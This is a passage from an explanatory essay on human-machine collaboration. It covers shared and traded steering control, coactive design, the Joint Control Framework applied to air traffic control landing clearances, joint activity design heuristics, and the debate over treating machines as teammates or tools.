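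A driver can also hold the wheel without contributing much. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator. Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow guidance of fixed strength. Guidance that adjusted its strength to muscle activity in the driver's forearm reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with both fixed guidance and none. A short experiment cannot show whether loosening one's grip is a sensible way to use a reliable system or the beginning of dependence.

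Critics of continuous guidance cite research on how people learn movements to argue that constant help can prevent drivers from retaining robust skills. They want the machine to help only when the driver exceeds a tolerance. The half-metre systems work this way, and they fit mutual preservation well because the driver does all the ordinary steering. However, lane-keeping is less accurate in ordinary driving.

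De Winter and colleagues debated shared versus traded control in their lectures for ten years. One of them thinks haptic shared control can remedy the pitfalls of automation, and another thinks traded control would do more for road safety. They agree that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. This is plausible because a machine that can steer alone and give plenty of notice before a handover frees the driver to do something else. If the machine's limits can change suddenly, a driver who is already steering needs less time to take full control.

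But they know of only a few studies that directly compared the two. In dense traffic around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, drivers preferred a gas pedal that pushed back as they approached the car ahead to adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance automatically, mainly because they had to keep switching the cruise control off and on. This favours shared control, but it concerns annoyance rather than skill. To study skill, researchers would have to follow drivers with and without guidance for a long time, which is difficult to arrange.

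### What joint activity requires

A force on the steering wheel can convey which way the machine is steering and how strongly, but not whether it is avoiding a cyclist or has misread a road marking. Much joint work also involves no shared physical control. An air traffic controller and her software, for example, have to coordinate through displays, messages and what each can detect of the other's actions.

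In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues described what joint activity requires. The parties need a basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to pursue common goals and keep the coordination going. Someone who can no longer do her part, for example, has to tell the others. The parties also have to be predictable enough for others to plan around them, and willing to change what they are doing when priorities change. Finally, they need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions, and they have to repair it when they discover differences in what they know or assume.

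By this standard, the autopilot that compensated for a Boeing 747's failing engine was a poor partner, because it did not make the crew aware that it was running out of room to compensate.

In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into a design method called coactive design. It has three main requirements. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, knowledge and intentions. Predictability means that, when planning its own actions, each can rely on what the other will do. Directability means each can influence what the other does. The designer starts with how the parties depend on one another. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, reports that in 2018 Johnson's group still gave interdependence priority over the division of labour.

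The method uses a table to work out these dependencies. Here is a simplified one for clearing an aircraft to land, supposing the control tower has a machine that monitors the runway with cameras and ground radar.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can assist | What the controller must see | What the machine must detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the aircraft | Either | The other can cross-check | Position and call sign | Radar position and flight plan |
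| Judge the wind | Controller | Machine can flag gusts | Current wind and the age of the reading | Wind speed and direction |
| Check that the runway is clear | Either in good weather, neither alone in fog | Each can cover the other's blind spots | Objects found, and any stretch the sensors cannot cover | Objects on the runway, and any stretch the controller has asked it to watch |
| Give the clearance | Controller | Machine can warn of an obstacle | Any warning still unresolved | Which aircraft she has cleared, and for which runway |
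| Watch until the aircraft has landed | Either | The other can keep watching too | Whether the machine is still monitoring | Whether the clearance still stands |

In clear weather, the controller and the machine can each check the runway alone, and help from the other makes the check more reliable, but in fog each needs the other. A designer who compared their abilities only once would miss this change. Giving the whole check to the machine would also be open to the substitution objection, because the controller also learns about the traffic by looking.

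The three requirements then become specific features. The machine has to show that the last 300 metres of runway are outside its view. It has to give warnings early enough that the controller can rely on having them before she clears an aircraft. She also needs a way to tell it to watch a crossing where a van is waiting.

Every such feature also takes some of her attention. Vogl and colleagues reported that a transparent display raised aviators' workload, although their averages did little to support this. Designers still have to decide which information is worth showing, because the table lists candidates but doesn't rank them.

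### A landing clearance, point by point

A table of dependencies doesn't show timing. Lundberg and Johansson developed the Joint Control Framework to describe how joint work unfolds over time. They mark when the operator can receive information about the process (perception points), decide what to do (decision points), and affect the process (action points). They place these points on six parallel lines, like notes on a musical score, with time running from left to right.

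Each line is a level of control. Level 1 concerns physical objects and their properties, level 2 how a plan applies to the current case, and level 3 general plans and procedures. Level 4 concerns values and trade-offs, level 5 the purpose of the work, and level 6 the kind of situation. The table follows their analysis of a landing clearance in a control tower simulator and shows the levels in brackets.

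| Part of the episode | Perception | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Position and call sign on radar (1) | The aircraft is ready to land (6) | None |
| Wind | Wind reading (1) | The landing can go ahead as planned (3) | Tell the pilot the wind (1) |
| Runway | Several looks along the runway (1) | The runway is clear (2), so the aircraft can land (6) | Clear the pilot to land (3) on a named runway (1) |

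The controller perceives only what is at level 1 but makes decisions at levels 2, 3 and 6, so she has to use her own expertise to connect them. A display that reported "runway clear" would do part of that work for her, but if she doubted the report, she would need to see the individual objects it was based on.

Lundberg and Johansson contrast this episode with a design concept for managing drones over a city. The operator sees congestion as a heat map and sets a limit on it, both at level 4, and the automation decides which drones may take off. She no longer has to infer congestion from the positions of individual drones. The difficulty now is understanding why the automation refused a particular flight and judging whether it was right.

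The notation is useful for finding such gaps between what a person has to decide and what a display shows her, but it does not measure how hard they are to close. When Lundberg and Johansson published the framework in 2020, they had not compared the effort of using it with that of other methods, or applied it in a completed design project.

### Fourteen heuristics

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer fourteen rules of thumb for designers who want something quicker than a full analysis. They drew the rules from a review of 120 articles and group them under five things a team has to do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, take one another's perspective and coordinate.

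One rule is to show data in context. For example, a hospital monitor may keep sounding an alarm because a marathon runner's resting heart rate is below the usual threshold. If the display also shows the runner's normal rate, staff can see that the threshold doesn't suit this patient. Another rule is to organise data so that unusual events, even ones the designer didn't foresee, produce a visibly different pattern. Under the rules on adaptability, designers should make a machine no more assertive than it needs to be and have it defer to people.

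Eight practitioners used an early version of the rules to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised the rules in response. Thirteen others then evaluated two technologies each, rating how well each technology followed each rule and commenting on the wording, and the researchers revised the rules again.

These trials tested whether designers could understand and apply the rules, not whether operators perform better with technologies that score well. The final wording of the rules also postdates the last trial. Morey and Rayo's experiment with nursing students suggests a way to test operator performance. Researchers could build two displays for the same algorithm, one that follows the rules and one that breaks them, and compare how people perform with each when the algorithm is right and when it is wrong.

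### Teammates or tools?

Klein and his colleagues wanted machines to become "team players", a term Jalaeian and colleagues also use. They argue that machines now do so much of the work that people have to coordinate with them. Ordinary usability rules help a person give a command and understand the response, but they help much less when a machine detects something first, changes its plan or reaches the limit of what it can do. Unless designers build in support for coordination, the operator has to do all of it.

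Shneiderman shares Lintern's worry about how developers will interpret talk of machines as teammates. He wants powerful tools under human control instead, and Koon quotes him as favouring those that "amplify, augment, empower, and enhance humans".

Koon applies the tool approach to reasoning with AI. He criticises systems that issue a recommendation and then defend it, and prefers ones that help a person test her own hypothesis or explore what would happen under different assumptions. The user decides when to use the machine and what to ask it, and draws her own conclusion. Woods made a similar proposal in 1985, but he also co-wrote the 2004 call for machines that are team players. The two positions are closer than their vocabulary suggests, since under both, people should be able to see, predict and direct what the machine does.

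They would still build different systems for the control tower. Suppose the controller is about to clear an aircraft to land without looking at the far end of the runway, where a van has stopped. A tool in Shneiderman's sense might mark the van in red on her runway map and sound an alarm if she gives the clearance. It has to detect the van and the clearance, but it needs no information about what she is thinking.

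Automation that acted as a team player would also follow the operator's work. Lundberg and Johansson describe how it could record what she looks at, infer which task she is doing, and check whether she has inspected the runway before giving a clearance. If she had missed the far end of the runway, it could point this out before she spoke to the pilot. It could also spare her many needless alarms by staying silent when she had already seen the van and was waiting for it to move.

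The weak point is the inference from gaze, which Lundberg and Johansson warn may be impossible when different tasks involve looking at the same things. A controller may also look straight at a van without registering it, and a machine that took her glance as proof would then give no warning when she most needed one. Saariluoma, Myllylä and Cañas (2026), in *Metascience of Content-Based Cognitive Ergonomics*, set an even more demanding standard for joint cognitive systems, requiring the machine to interpret a person's meanings and actions correctly and adapt as her state changes. The more a design depends on meeting that standard, the more harm a misreading can do.

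A designer could combine the two by letting the model of the operator add reminders but never suppress an alarm about a real obstacle. The controller would get more alerts than she would from a perfect teammate, but the alarm about the van would still sound if the model was wrong about where her attention was.

Shneiderman's hope of combining high human control with high machine control also has a limit. A driver and a machine can both contribute a great deal as long as they steer the same way. When they steer in different directions, the wheel can have only one angle, and raising the gain moves it towards the machine's target angle. Whether the machine is called a tool or a teammate, the designer still has to choose the gain and decide whether the driver can overpower the motor.
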